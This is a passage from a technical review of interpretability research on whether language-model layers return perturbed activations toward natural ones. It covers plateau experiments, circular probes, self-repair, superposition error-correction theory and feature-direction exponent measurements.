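Their simpler recipe replaced each active feature with another that is active about equally often, and kept the original strengths. A more elaborate recipe also preserved how similar the strongest feature's direction was to those of the others. They used the resulting vectors first as targets, to see how far a natural activation could move toward them before its output jumped, and then as starting points, to see whether they had plateaus of their own. Each distance in the table is the average distance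 at which the last layer's activation changed fastest. The percentages come from a separate run that divided the path to each target into 100 equal steps.

| Vector | Distance to the jump when used as a target | Share of the way to the target | Plateau when used as a starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural activation | 20.6 | 52% | Widest |
| Random vector with natural mean and covariance | 26.2 | 65% | Narrower |
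| SAE features, matched for frequency | 24.8 | 57% | Narrowest |
| SAE features, also matched for similarity | 21.7 | 56% | About the same as for the random vector |

The more elaborate vectors behaved almost like natural activations when used as targets, partly because they lay nearer to the starting point than the simpler ones. They did no better than random vectors when used as starting points. Errors in the SAE can't explain this second result, because the SAE's reconstructions of natural activations did have plateaus. The plateaus were much weaker after the researchers replaced the features in those reconstructions with others from the same dictionary.

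This is a problem for the simplest version of feature-specific error correction, in which any sparse combination of features should be stable. It fits the manifold conjecture better, and also Finlayson and colleagues' basins, since an arbitrary combination of features need not lie near the natural set. But the SAE's features may not be the ones the model uses, and even in the more elaborate vectors, the similarities among features did not closely match those in natural activations. Heimersheim and Mendel had also proposed a test that adds or removes only a couple of features. If the plateau remained after these small edits but not after a complete exchange of features, that would show how far the stable set extends.

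These experiments covered one layer of one small model, but later work gives stronger support for the contrast between natural and synthetic activations. In 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim treated plateaus as established and designed experiments around them on six newer models. Heimersheim co-authored all the plateau experiments described so far, so evidence from a different method is especially useful. Finlayson and colleagues studied how layers transform low-dimensional curves in activation space and also found that natural activations differ from synthetic ones with a similar distribution.

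### Noise that models can report

A model can detect a perturbation that hardly affects the next word. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, mentioned earlier, tests whether a model can pick out which of two sentences was perturbed. The researchers used eight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters and perturbed the attention and MLP outputs at every layer. Chance accuracy is 50 per cent. At high enough strengths, every model reached around 80 per cent or more, and most reached 100 per cent.

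The models also had some success detecting perturbations when given a single sentence and a yes-or-no question. Without a perturbation, no model answered "yes" more than 12.6 per cent of the time. At the highest strengths tested, most models answered "yes" at least 95.9 per cent of the time for Gaussian noise and at least 66 per cent for dropout. Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3.1 32B and Gemma 4 31B did less well. Telling the two kinds of perturbation apart was much harder, and only two Qwen models became more accurate at it as both perturbations grew stronger.

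The models did not detect weak perturbations in the two-sentence test. Llama 3.1 8B performed at chance up to a dropout rate of 6 per cent, and Seed-OSS 36B up to 36 per cent. This is consistent with the layers absorbing small perturbations, but the perturbations may instead have left a trace too faint for the models to use.

The researchers added noise at every layer, so few layers remained to remove the noise added late. They therefore also perturbed only the first third of the layers, and accuracy was marginally better. But the model may still have removed the noise at the perturbed positions. The question comes after the sentences, and attention at its tokens can read from earlier positions at every layer, so it could have picked up the noise before later layers removed it from the sentence. The experiment shows that a model doesn't erase every effect of the noise, but it doesn't show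 whether the perturbed activations themselves return to the natural set.

The same noise can change a model's answer to one question while barely affecting its answer to another. When the researchers asked control questions about the sentences' content, such as which one was about animals, every model had a range of noise strengths at which it detected the perturbation but still answered these easy questions correctly at least 95 per cent of the time. An unchanged output therefore shows only that the model was insensitive to the perturbation in that task, not that the activation returned to the natural set.

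## Whether perturbed activations return toward natural ones across layers

If perturbed activations return to the natural set, they must do so in the layers between the perturbation and the output. Several studies have examined those layers directly.

### Three ways a perturbation can fade

Later layers may not respond to a displacement at all, in which case the residual connection carries it intact to the last layer.

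The residual stream may also dilute a perturbation. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, found that most entries of Llama 3.1 8B's activations grow in magnitude from layer to layer. If an activation grows from length 20 to length 200, a displacement that stays at length 2 shrinks from 10 per cent of the activation's length to 1 per cent. Most transformer blocks rescale their input to a standard length before using it (layer normalization, or LayerNorm), so they respond to the displacement's size relative to the activation.

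Alternatively, a later block may shrink the displacement by adding a vector that points in the opposite direction. If the displacement has length 2 and the added vector has length 1.5, a displacement of length 0.5 remains. Only this kind of fading could map an activation back onto the manifold, because in the other two cases the whole displacement is still in the residual stream.

Two ratios help to tell these cases apart. Let x be a natural activation, δ a small displacement, and F the map from the layer where the displacement enters to some later layer. The gain g compares the lengths of the displacement after and before, and the contraction ratio c makes the same comparison relative to the length of the activation:

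g(δ) = ‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖ / ‖δ‖

c(δ) = g(δ) · ‖x‖ / ‖F(x)‖

Write c_T for the average contraction ratio of tangential displacements and c_N for that of normal ones, and likewise g_T and g_N. The following values are illustrative:

| What the layers do | g_T | g_N | c_T | c_N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy every displacement; the stream keeps its length | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copy every displacement; the stream grows tenfold | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
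| Shrink every displacement to a quarter; the stream grows tenfold | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Shrink normal displacements by half and let tangential ones grow with the stream, tenfold | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.05 |

Only the last row fits the manifold account. To support that account, c_N has to be clearly lower than c_T, because dilution also produces a low c_N.

Even this comparison can miss a return, because a displacement normal to the earlier layer's natural set may become tangential to the later layer's natural set. The activation would then be natural again, although c_N was high. A complete test would therefore also split the displacement at the later layer into tangential and normal parts. None of the experiments below measures c_T and c_N separately, so each is only a partial test.

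### Plateaus form gradually, in the MLPs

In October 2025, Matthew Shinkle and Stefan Heimersheim examined how plateaus form in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. Like Janiak and colleagues, they moved the last token's activation in steps between its values on two prompts that differed only in that token, but they recorded the result at every later layer. If A and B are the activations of the two ordinary runs at a given layer and x is the activation of the patched run, their measure is:

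d = ‖x − A‖ / (‖x − A‖ + ‖x − B‖)

Dilution can't produce a plateau in this measure. Anything the layers add equally to every run cancels out of the distances, so layers that only copied the displacement would give a nearly straight line from 0 to 1. Shinkle and Heimersheim instead found that the plateaus became flatter, and the boundary between them sharper, with each successive layer. The number of layers between the patch and the measurement mattered most, though early layers had a somewhat stronger effect than late ones.

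Another experiment froze parts of the model by setting a block's output to its average over all the steps. Freezing the attention outputs changed the curves little, while freezing the MLP outputs removed the plateaus completely. LayerNorm was not necessary, since a version of GPT-2 Large without it gave almost the same curves, although that version came from retraining a model that originally had LayerNorm.

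The MLPs' sensitivity to their input also peaked at the boundaries. Shinkle and Heimersheim measured this sensitivity as the square root of the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of an MLP's output with respect to its input. More of the MLPs' hidden units switched on or off per unit of distance at the boundaries than elsewhere.

These results show that the layers transform the displacement, but not that they remove it. Suppose two prompts' activations, A and B, start one unit apart, and later MLPs add five units in a perpendicular direction, but only to activations more than halfway from A to B. An activation 30 per cent of the way from A to B is still 0.3 units from A after those MLPs. But its distance from B has grown from 0.7 to about 5.05, so d has fallen from 0.3 to 0.06. The curve therefore has a plateau, even though the whole original displacement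 remains.

The Jacobian results fit this second explanation at least as well. For an MLP to cancel a displacement, its output has to change by about the same amount in the opposite direction. If its Jacobian is near zero, its output barely changes, and the residual connection carries the displacement forward. Low sensitivity on the plateau and high sensitivity at the boundary therefore suggest that the MLPs mainly push the two prompts apart. But sensitivity on the plateaus is low only relative to the peak, and 36 layers that each cancelled a small share of the displacement could still remove most of it. The evidence also comes mainly from one pair of prompts with a plateau and one pair without.

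Networks of other kinds also expand space near boundaries. *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries* (2023) measured how much a network's internal representation magnifies a small area around each input. In wide networks with random weights, this magnification depends only on the input's distance from the origin. Training on a classification task increased it along the borders between classes. These experiments used two-dimensional toy tasks and networks trained on images, although Finlayson and colleagues cite a later version of the paper, *How does training shape the Riemannian geometry of neural network representations?* (Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues, 2026), as prior evidence of error correction in language models.

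This makes it plausible that training also creates boundaries in language models, as Janiak and colleagues observed. But magnification combines all directions into one number. If a map stretches tangential displacements tenfold and shrinks normal ones to a tenth, a small rectangle with one side in each direction keeps the same area. Magnification therefore can't show the difference between c_T and c_N.

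### A circular probe

The most extensive study of what layers do around natural activations is the one by Finlayson and colleagues, most of whom work at or with the interpretability company Goodfire. They rotate an activation x toward a perpendicular unit direction u, as in the norm-matched perturbations described earlier, but continue all the way round a circle centred on the origin:

γ(θ) = ‖x‖ (u sin θ + x̂ cos θ)

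Here x̂ is the unit vector in the direction of x. Every point on the circle has the same length, and θ = 0 gives the activation itself. The researchers pass the circle through one or more blocks f and study the resulting closed curve, η(θ) = f(γ(θ)). They had first tried straight lines, but the very long vectors at the ends behaved differently, because a block that normalizes its input adds almost the same vector to all of them.

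The two measurements are norm growth and speed. Norm growth is the output's length divided by the input's, ‖η(θ)‖/‖γ(θ)‖. Speed is the length of the derivative of η with respect to θ, which measures how far apart the blocks move neighbouring points on the circle. Dividing the speed by ‖η(θ)‖ gives the contraction ratio c for a small step along the circle. If the natural set has few dimensions, a random u is almost entirely normal to it, so at θ = 0 this ratio approximates c_N.

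The researchers compared natural activations from Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B with three kinds of synthetic ones:

- Norm-matched activations point in random directions, with lengths distributed like those of natural activations.
- Shuffled activations take each coordinate from a different natural activation, which preserves the mean and variance of every coordinate but not the correlations between coordinates.
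- Gaussian activations come from a normal distribution with the mean and full covariance of natural activations.

The Gaussian control is the most demanding. If a measurement separates Gaussian from natural activations, the natural activations must have structure that their covariance does not capture. The dimension estimates alone could not establish this.

Norm growth was modest around natural activations and higher further round the circle. Natural activations often lay on a small local peak within the low-growth region. Gaussian and shuffled activations also fell in the region but not on a peak, except for a very small one in Qwen. Norm-matched activations fell outside the region.

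A simple threshold on norm growth distinguished most natural activations from Gaussian ones. Its AUROC is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen natural activation above a randomly chosen Gaussian one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the best layer, the AUROC was 0.983 in Llama, 0.997 in OLMo and 0.965 in Qwen. Near the end of the model, it fell to 0.555 in Llama and to chance in Qwen.

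Speed was low around each activation and peaked at about 90 degrees on either side. No fixed matrix could produce both this pattern and the one in norm growth. If f multiplied its input by a matrix, the speed at any angle would equal the norm of the output 90 degrees further around the circle. Because norm growth was low at the activation and high at 90 degrees, speed would then be high at the activation, but Finlayson and colleagues found it was low. The blocks must therefore treat different parts of the circle differently.

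We would expect the low speed if the blocks contract normal displacements, but it isn't specific to natural activations. For a single layer, natural and synthetic activations had similar speed profiles. The researchers also define compression relative to the surroundings, so a point can lie in a low-speed region even if the blocks leave displacements there the same size.

### Synthetic activations that shrink

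At many layers, the synthetic activations became shorter. To see why this is surprising, let c be the vector that a block adds to the activation x. The squared length of the result is:

‖x + c‖² = ‖x‖² + 2 x·c + ‖c‖²

When a block adds an update c to an activation x, the result is shorter than x only if x·c is below −‖c‖²/2, so the update must partly oppose the activation. If x has length 20 and c has length 4, their cosine similarity must be below −0.1. This would hardly ever happen by chance in 4,096 dimensions, where the cosine similarity of random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.016. An update unrelated to x would be nearly perpendicular to it and would lengthen it slightly, to 20.4.

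This rules out both dilution and a failure to respond, but it doesn't show which part of the activation the block partly cancels. Suppose a synthetic activation of length 20 consists of a natural part of length 12 and a perpendicular unnatural part of length 16. Halving the unnatural part would shorten the activation to 14.4 and bring it closer to the natural set. Halving the natural part would also shorten it, to 17.1, but would bring it no closer. Natural activations generally grow from layer to layer, so shrinkage by itself moves an activation's length further from the natural range.

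Finlayson and colleagues also found that when they inserted synthetic activations into Llama, the activations' norm growth gradually approached that of natural activations over later layers. Norm-matched synthetic activations first grew very fast, then slowly, and then at close to the natural rate. The researchers infer from this that the model moves synthetic activations into more natural regions.

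Norm growth is only a proxy for naturalness, though, and it can converge even if the activations don't become more natural. A perpendicular update of length 5 lengthens a stream of length 10 by 12 per cent, but a stream of length 50 by only 0.5 per cent. Once a stream is much longer than its updates, its growth rate is close to 1 whatever it contains. A random activation that quickly becomes very long could therefore reach a natural growth rate because of its length alone.

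A second test is harder to explain this way. The researchers drew a new circle through the synthetic activation at each layer from 13 to 28 in Llama. The norm-matched activation moved almost immediately into a region of low growth, and the shuffled one eventually reached a local peak of the kind natural activations occupy. So the model's response to the space around the activation became more natural, not just the growth of the activation itself. This is the best available evidence that layers move unnatural activations toward natural ones. However, the test doesn't measure distance to the natural set, and synthetic activations are an extreme case because they aren't small perturbations of any particular text's activation.

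### Barriers between natural activations

Finlayson and colleagues also drew circles through two activations. Between two natural activations from random texts, the speed after several layers rose to a peak, which they call a velocity barrier. Two Gaussian or two shuffled activations usually shared a single region of low speed. In a new set of 128 natural pairs, barrier height separated natural from Gaussian pairs with an AUROC of 0.963 in Llama, 0.984 in OLMo and 0.938 in Qwen. Shuffled pairs were easier to distinguish from natural ones, with AUROCs from 0.980 to 0.996.

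The researchers used a sphere instead of a circle to map the space between three natural activations. In OLMo, the three activations lay in separate low-expansion regions, close together on one side of the sphere. They conclude that natural activations occupy a cluster of distinct basins, and that layers push these basins apart. They later used the basins to improve steering between languages, which suggests that the boundaries between basins affect the model's behaviour.

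Separate basins are equally compatible with a single continuous manifold and with isolated clusters, like the weekdays that Gupta and colleagues studied. A circular path between two activations takes a short route through the surrounding space, and a curved manifold may take a different one. For example, a straight path between opposite points on the rim of a bowl leaves the rim immediately. The path between two activations can therefore cross a barrier even if a continuous manifold connects them by going around it.

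The most important evidence for the conjecture would come from movement within a basin. If two activations for the same token in slightly different contexts kept their relative distance while random displacements shrank, c_T would exceed c_N. Finlayson and colleagues left the study of such similar activations to later work, and the pairs of unrelated natural activations they used are too far apart to serve as tangential displacements.

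In some experiments, the researchers also removed all context except a token that marks the start of the text, to isolate the MLPs. Like Shinkle and Heimersheim, they consider the MLPs mainly responsible for error correction. Norm growth was similar when they kept the context. When context is present, attention can bring in undisturbed information from earlier positions, and a later layer may rebuild part of what the perturbation destroyed. This could return an activation close to its original path even if the model has no general tendency to move points onto a manifold. Removing the context rules out this kind of repair, so any contraction must come from the activation itself.

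### Layers that oppose the previous layer

Contraction requires blocks to add vectors that oppose what is already in the stream. Many models do this even on ordinary text. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026; revised from a 2025 conference paper) compares what each layer adds to the stream with what the next layer adds. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 models, the cosine similarity between the two averaged about −0.2. Layers further apart mostly added unrelated or mutually reinforcing vectors. The opposition was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, and in OLMo 7B it appeared only during training.

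The next layer responds directly to the previous one. Scaling the previous layer's contribution up or down strengthened or weakened the next layer's opposition to it roughly in proportion. When the contribution was removed, the next layer sometimes added a vector in the direction of the missing one.

To find which directions a layer counteracts, researchers computed its Jacobian J, which describes its response to a small change, and averaged J with its transpose. If an eigenvector of this symmetric matrix has eigenvalue λ, a small displacement Δ along it leaves the layer with a component of (1 + λ)Δ in its original direction. If λ = −1, the layer cancels that component. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues were negative. The researchers then examined the 50 eigenvectors along which the previous layer's contribution was largest, which together accounted for at least 15 per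 cent of its variance. Many of these had eigenvalues near −1 and others had eigenvalues near 0.5, so the layer largely cancelled some parts of that contribution and strengthened others.

A random displacement is spread over all the eigenvectors, so the average response along it depends on the average eigenvalue, not on how many are negative. A layer with 3,000 negative eigenvalues can therefore still strengthen random noise on average. If those eigenvalues were each −0.05 and the other 1,096 were each 0.5, the average would be about 0.1. A layer may also add a vector perpendicular to the displacement. If it cancels 10 per cent of a displacement of length 1 and adds a perpendicular vector of length 0.5, the total displacement grows to about 1.03.

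The eigenvalues also don't show which of these directions lie along the natural set. The vectors that a layer opposes come from the previous layer's ordinary output, so they are part of natural activations. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that layers add several candidate features and that the next layer removes the wrong ones. For example, when a model reads the digits "202" at the end of "1,808,202", one layer might add features for hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next might use the context to keep only millions. They didn't test this idea. If it is right, the process selects among features and doesn't require a low-dimensional set.

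This opposition and plateaus also seem to occur without each other. Patrawala and colleagues did not find the opposition in GPT-2 or Phi models, but other researchers found plateaus or stable regions in both families. They did find it in Gemma models, where Janiak and colleagues saw no stable regions, though the two teams may not have used the same versions of these models. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout may explain why GPT-2 and Phi differ from the rest. Dropout is also the most direct way to train a model to remove noise, so the lack of opposition in GPT-2 and Phi is a further sign that opposition is not the mechanism behind robustness to noise.

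### Repair after part of a model is removed

Models can also compensate for missing components. McGrath et al. (2023) removed entire layers and found that later layers made up for part of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) studied the same effect for individual attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer, in models including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 7B.

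Rushing and Nanda replaced an attention head's output with its output on an unrelated text and measured the score of the correct next token. If the head had directly contributed 0.5 to this score but the score fell by only 0.2, later parts of the model made up the other 0.3. They call this self-repair. It occurred for many late heads, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the later layers overcompensated, and the prediction improved.

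Some of the repair comes from the final LayerNorm, without any correction by later layers. A head's output often points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. LayerNorm then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that remains. If the stream's length falls from 100 to 98 and the remaining components contribute 15 to the correct token's score, their contribution rises by about 0.3. Rushing and Nanda estimate, very roughly, that this effect offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct contribution. In an experiment that measured only the output, it could easily look like error correction.

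Another part comes from MLP neurons that normally cancel some of what the head adds. If a head adds a vector v and a later neuron subtracts 0.7v, the net contribution is 0.3v. When the head is removed, the neuron stops subtracting, so the stream loses only 0.3v. This is active contraction, equivalent to an eigenvalue of −0.7 in the analysis by Patrawala and colleagues. A few neurons often accounted for much of this cancellation, but they differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia 160M, no neuron was among the ten most important for more than 16 per cent of the tokens examined.

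Self-repair thus shows that later layers can counteract a change. But Rushing and Nanda measured whether the model recovered the correct word, not whether the activation became natural. They also caution that such interventions never occur in training, so self-repair may be a by-product of mechanisms that serve other purposes.

### Distance to the natural set

Two studies come closer to following a perturbed activation through the model. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, added vectors for concepts such as betrayal to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In later layers, the cosine similarity between the perturbed and unperturbed runs moved back toward 1, and the component along the added vector decreased.

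Dilution alone could explain the recovery in cosine similarity. If a stream of length 10 is displaced by a perpendicular vector of length 10, its cosine similarity with the original is 0.71. If the stream then grows to length 100 and the displacement stays the same, the similarity rises to 0.995. Dilution can't shorten the displacement, so if its component along the added vector shrinks in absolute length, later layers must have written in the opposite direction. Even then, they might have copied the concept into other directions.

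The perturbation also left traces at other token positions. When Hahami and colleagues added a vector to one of ten sentences at layer 2, the model could name the sentence with up to 88 per cent accuracy, where chance was 10 per cent. When they added the vector after about layer 8, accuracy fell to chance. They argue that attention needs enough layers to carry the signal to other positions before the perturbed position recovers. But their vectors had a fixed length, so they were larger relative to the residual stream in early layers, where its norm is smaller. This may account for some of the difference.

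Fernando and Guitchounts moved activations in Llama 3.1 8B to points on a grid and checked whether they rejoined the model's usual path through the layers. They describe the paths as self-correcting, with attractor-like behaviour in the lower layers. Their grid lay in the plane of the two directions along which activations varied most, and they set the components in all other directions to their average values. A random displacement in 4,096 dimensions has only about 0.05 per cent of its squared length in any given plane, so a return within the plane is little evidence of a return in the other dimensions. They also chose the two directions from all layers together, and activations grow with depth, so the plane may mainly represent depth. Activations could then converge in it because each layer adds a large component that is the same for every input.

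Both studies measure the distance to a single path, either the unperturbed run's path or an average one. The conjecture concerns the distance to the whole set of natural activations, and an activation can return to that set without returning to its original path. No published study appears to perturb an activation and track its distance to the natural activations at each later layer.

A return toward the manifold is hard to detect partly because samples of natural activations are sparse. If the nearest sampled activation is 10 units away along the manifold, a displacement of 2 units perpendicular to the manifold increases the distance only to 10.2, so removing that displacement completely would reduce the measured distance by just 2 per cent. To detect a return, a researcher would first have to estimate the manifold's local directions, for instance from many small variations of the same text,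 and then measure how far the perturbed activation lies outside them.

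## Whether the robustness depends on feature directions

Researchers don't need to locate the set of natural activations to check whether a model responds more to perturbations in some directions than in others. Feature-specific error correction, the main alternative to the manifold conjecture, predicts that it does.

### Computing with overlapping features

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) developed the theory behind this prediction in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*. In their setup, each feature is either present (1) or absent (0), and only a few are present at a time. The network must compute the AND of every pair of features, which is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. With one neuron per pair, 20,000 features would need about 200 million neurons.

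Superposition makes this possible with far fewer neurons. Each neuron adds up a small random subset of the features and subtracts 1, so it is active only when at least two features in its subset are present. A later layer reads the AND of two features by averaging the neurons whose subsets contain both. If both features are present, all of these neurons are active. Otherwise only a few happen to be active, so the average stays near zero.

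This causes interference, meaning that when a layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with a vector for that feature, the result is slightly wrong. Hänni and colleagues require every reading to be within some ε of the true value, 0 or 1. They prove that it is not enough for present features to read higher than absent ones, because if the gap between the two can be arbitrarily small, in some cases no MLP layer can compute the AND in a form that the next layer could read.

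Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *The Ball and the Box* that for random feature directions, the interference on one reading is typically about √(k/d) in size, where k is the number of features present and d is the number of dimensions. With 20 features present in 4,096 dimensions, this is 0.07. The reading is then typically about −0.07 or 0.07 for an absent feature, and about 0.93 or 1.07 for a present one.

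Errors of this size do little harm in a single layer. But each layer's input includes the previous layer's errors, and Hänni and colleagues warn that these errors can grow exponentially. If every layer doubled them, the typical error would reach 0.56 after three more layers. An absent feature could then have a value of 0.56 and a present one 0.44.

### How a threshold removes the interference

Hänni and colleagues solve this by inserting error-correction layers. These use a function that rounds readings toward 0 or 1:

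round(x) = 3 · [ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3)]

The function returns 0 for inputs below 1/3 and 1 for inputs above 2/3, and rises linearly in between. In the example, the error after one doubling is 0.14. The function rounds a reading of 0.14 to 0 and one of 0.86 to 1, which removes the error and keeps the signal. The layer must then write the features back as overlapping directions, which creates new interference of about 0.07, so some error always remains but it stops accumulating.

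The full construction has too few neurons to round each feature separately. Each neuron instead adds up the readings of many features with random signs, and a longer staircase function rounds the total to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2. A network of width d that alternates these rounding layers with computing layers can carry out very deep logical circuits with about d^1.5 features per layer, ignoring logarithmic factors.

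A network like this would have activation plateaus, and their width would depend on direction. Suppose it could round every feature separately, with no interference. A push of length L along the direction of an absent feature raises that feature's reading by L, so it crosses the threshold of 1/3 at a length of 0.33. A push along an even mixture of two feature directions raises each reading by only L/√2, so it must be 41 per cent longer, or 0.47, to cross the threshold. A random push in 4,096 dimensions changes a typical reading by L/64, and the largest change among 20,000 features would reach 1/3 only when the push was about 5 units long.

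Hänni and colleagues cite the plateaus in GPT-2 small as weak evidence that models correct errors. Their mechanism is related to a return to a manifold, because rounding moves a disturbed activation toward a clean combination of a few features, and in this theory those combinations are the natural activations. The theory is distinctive in that the correction works through a fixed list of directions.

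### Whether real networks could work this way

The theorems describe very wide networks, and the correction layer works less well at realistic widths. Each of its neurons combines about m/√(sd) readings, where m is the total number of features, s is the number present and d is the number of dimensions. With 20,000 features, 20 of them present, and 4,096 dimensions, that is about 70 readings. If each reading is off by 0.07 and the errors have random signs, the total is off by about 0.6, well over the limit of 1/3. This design would therefore fail in a model as wide as Llama 3.1 8B, though training might find a better one.

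Li and colleagues calculated more exactly how many dimensions a single layer of threshold units needs to compute every pairwise AND without error. With the best possible weights and thresholds, their leading-order formula gives about 2,800 dimensions for 20,000 features with 20 present. With 100 present, Heimersheim and Mendel's guess for GPT-2 small, it gives about 18,000, far more than that model's 768. But a language model doesn't need all 200 million ANDs, and it can tolerate some errors.

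Adler and Shavit proved different limits in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024). *Compressed Computation* (2025) summarizes their result as an exponential gap between the number of features an activation can store and the number of computations a network of the same size can perform. Evidence that models store features in superposition is therefore not evidence that they compute with many of them.

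Researchers can also easily mistake other behaviour for computation in superposition. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* re-examines a small network that seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. The network's apparent advantage disappeared when the researchers removed an unintended mixing of the inputs from the training targets. Hänni and colleagues note that a wide MLP layer with random weights already represents all pairwise ANDs in a readable form. A readable feature is therefore not evidence that the model uses it, and to test whether it does, researchers need to change the activation and measure the response.

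The theory also assumes that features are binary and sparse, and its creators consider both assumptions possible weaknesses. Rounding would destroy graded information, such as the overlapping, hill-shaped responses of the features for character counts. A function that sets small readings to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged would avoid this, and Hänni and colleagues recommend such a function for sparse autoencoders.

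### Comparing pure directions with their mixtures

Comparing feature directions with random ones can't separate the two accounts, because feature directions may run partly along the manifold. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim instead compare feature directions with mixtures of the same directions. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Take the last token's layer-2 activation from each of 30 five-token excerpts of web text.
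2. Choose two directions, such as one for wealth and one for gender. Remove the part of each that is parallel to the activation, and make the two perpendicular to each other.
3. Rotate each activation toward the wealth direction. Record the angle at which the median L2 distance in the second-to-last layer crosses a threshold. Do the same for gender.
4. Repeat this for mixtures of the two, cos φ · (wealth) + sin φ · (gender), with φ between 0 and 90 degrees.

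They call the angle at which the response reaches a threshold the plateau-breaking angle. The threshold is half the largest response along the less responsive of the two directions, so the response reaches it well up the slope, not at the edge of the flat part. They first tried one threshold for all directions, but the directions differed too much in sensitivity. Measured by KL divergence, the response along the most sensitive direction was about 70 times as large as along the least sensitive.

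If α₁ and α₂ are the breaking angles for the two pure directions, and α is the angle for the mixture with mixing angle φ, they fit the equation:

(sin α · cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α · sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1

This describes a superellipse. When p = 2, it is an ordinary ellipse, which is a circle in these rescaled coordinates. As p grows, the curve approaches a square. If it were a square, each direction would have its own threshold, and a mixture would cross only when one of its two parts was large enough by itself. This is the idealized case above, in which the mixture had to be 41 per cent longer.

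Because the equation divides each part by its own breaking angle, p doesn't measure how sensitive the two directions are. It measures only whether mixing them makes a push less effective. For two equally sensitive directions and an even mixture, cos φ and sin φ both equal 1/√2, and the equation reduces to:

sin α / sin α₁ = 2^(1/2 − 1/p)

The ratio is 1 at p = 2. The sine is 4.6 per cent larger for the mixture at p = 2.30 and 12 per cent larger at p = 3. If each pure direction crosses the threshold at 30 degrees, the mixture crosses at about 31.5 degrees for p = 2.30 and about 34 degrees for p = 3. The effect is small, so it takes many pairs to establish it.

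### Why an exponent of 2 cannot protect every feature

The equation comes from a simple model of the response to a displacement v:

R(v) = F(w₁|f₁·v|^p + w₂|f₂·v|^p + …)

Each f is a feature direction of length 1, each w is that feature's sensitivity, and F turns the sum into a response. Since F can be flat near zero, the model can describe a plateau with any exponent p, so the existence of a plateau does not determine p.

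With p = 2, the sum can be written as vᵀAv, where A is a matrix with one row per activation entry. In a 4,096-dimensional space, A has at most 4,096 nonzero eigenvalues, however many features the sum includes. If the eigenvalues are all equal, the model responds equally to every direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim point out that if they differ, some mixtures of the more sensitive features will produce a larger response than the least sensitive features do. In both cases, the model can't be more responsive along all the feature directions than along all other directions.

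A rough calculation shows how much the exponent matters. Suppose 20,000 equally weighted features have random directions in 4,096 dimensions. The table gives the approximate value of the sum for pushes of length 1. The last column is for a push along the mixture of many features to which the model is most sensitive at p = 2.

| Exponent | Along one feature | Along a typical random direction | Along the mixture |
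|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.9 | 4.9 | 10.3 |
| 2.3 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

At p = 2, the mixture has nearly twice the effect of a real feature, and a random push has almost as much effect as a real feature. At p = 2.3, features have more effect than random pushes but still less than the mixture. At p = 3, features clearly have more effect than both. An exponent above 2 is therefore needed to protect all the features, but one only slightly above 2 may not be enough.

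### Exponents in language models

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested three kinds of candidate feature directions. The first kind, contrastive directions, are average differences in activations between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They made 33 of these, for 14 concepts, 10 natural languages and 9 programming languages, and kept the 318 pairs of directions that were nearly perpendicular. The second kind was the 33 most active directions from a sparse autoencoder. The third kind came from MELBO, a method by Mack and Turner that uses no labelled examples and searches for the directions that most affect later layers.

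The controls were principal components, random directions, and random-difference directions. Each random-difference direction averages 30 differences between randomly paired activations, so it reflects how natural activations vary but not any one concept. The last column below gives the extra sine that an even mixture needs at the median exponent.

| Directions | Mean exponent | 95% interval | Median | Extra sine for an even mixture |
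|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 2.19 | 3.0% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 2.16 | 2.6% |
| Random-difference | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 1.97 | −0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 2.02 | 0.3% |

The contrastive result is the most secure. It held in six models: Gemma 2 9B, Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Aya Expanse 8B and Yi 1.5 9B. It also held when the researchers perturbed later layers, added vectors without fixing the length, halved or doubled the threshold, or took the starting activations from Chinese text or code. The mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 throughout. Gemma models seemed to lack sharply bounded stable regions, so an exponent above 2 may not require them.

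The MELBO result is weaker because its interval almost reaches 2 and overlaps with those of all three controls. The selection method may also raise the exponent, since a response that peaks at two directions has to fall somewhere between them, whatever causes the peaks.

Two of the controls, random directions and random-difference directions, show that the method doesn't produce high exponents by itself, but they can't distinguish feature-specific correction from a return to a manifold. An even mixture of two random directions is another random direction, so it should cross the threshold at about the same angle as the originals under any theory. The same is approximately true of random-difference directions, because each is already an average over many activations. The principal components are a better control, since a mixture of two isn't usually another principal component. Their exponent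 near 2 shows that large natural variation along a direction isn't enough to raise p.

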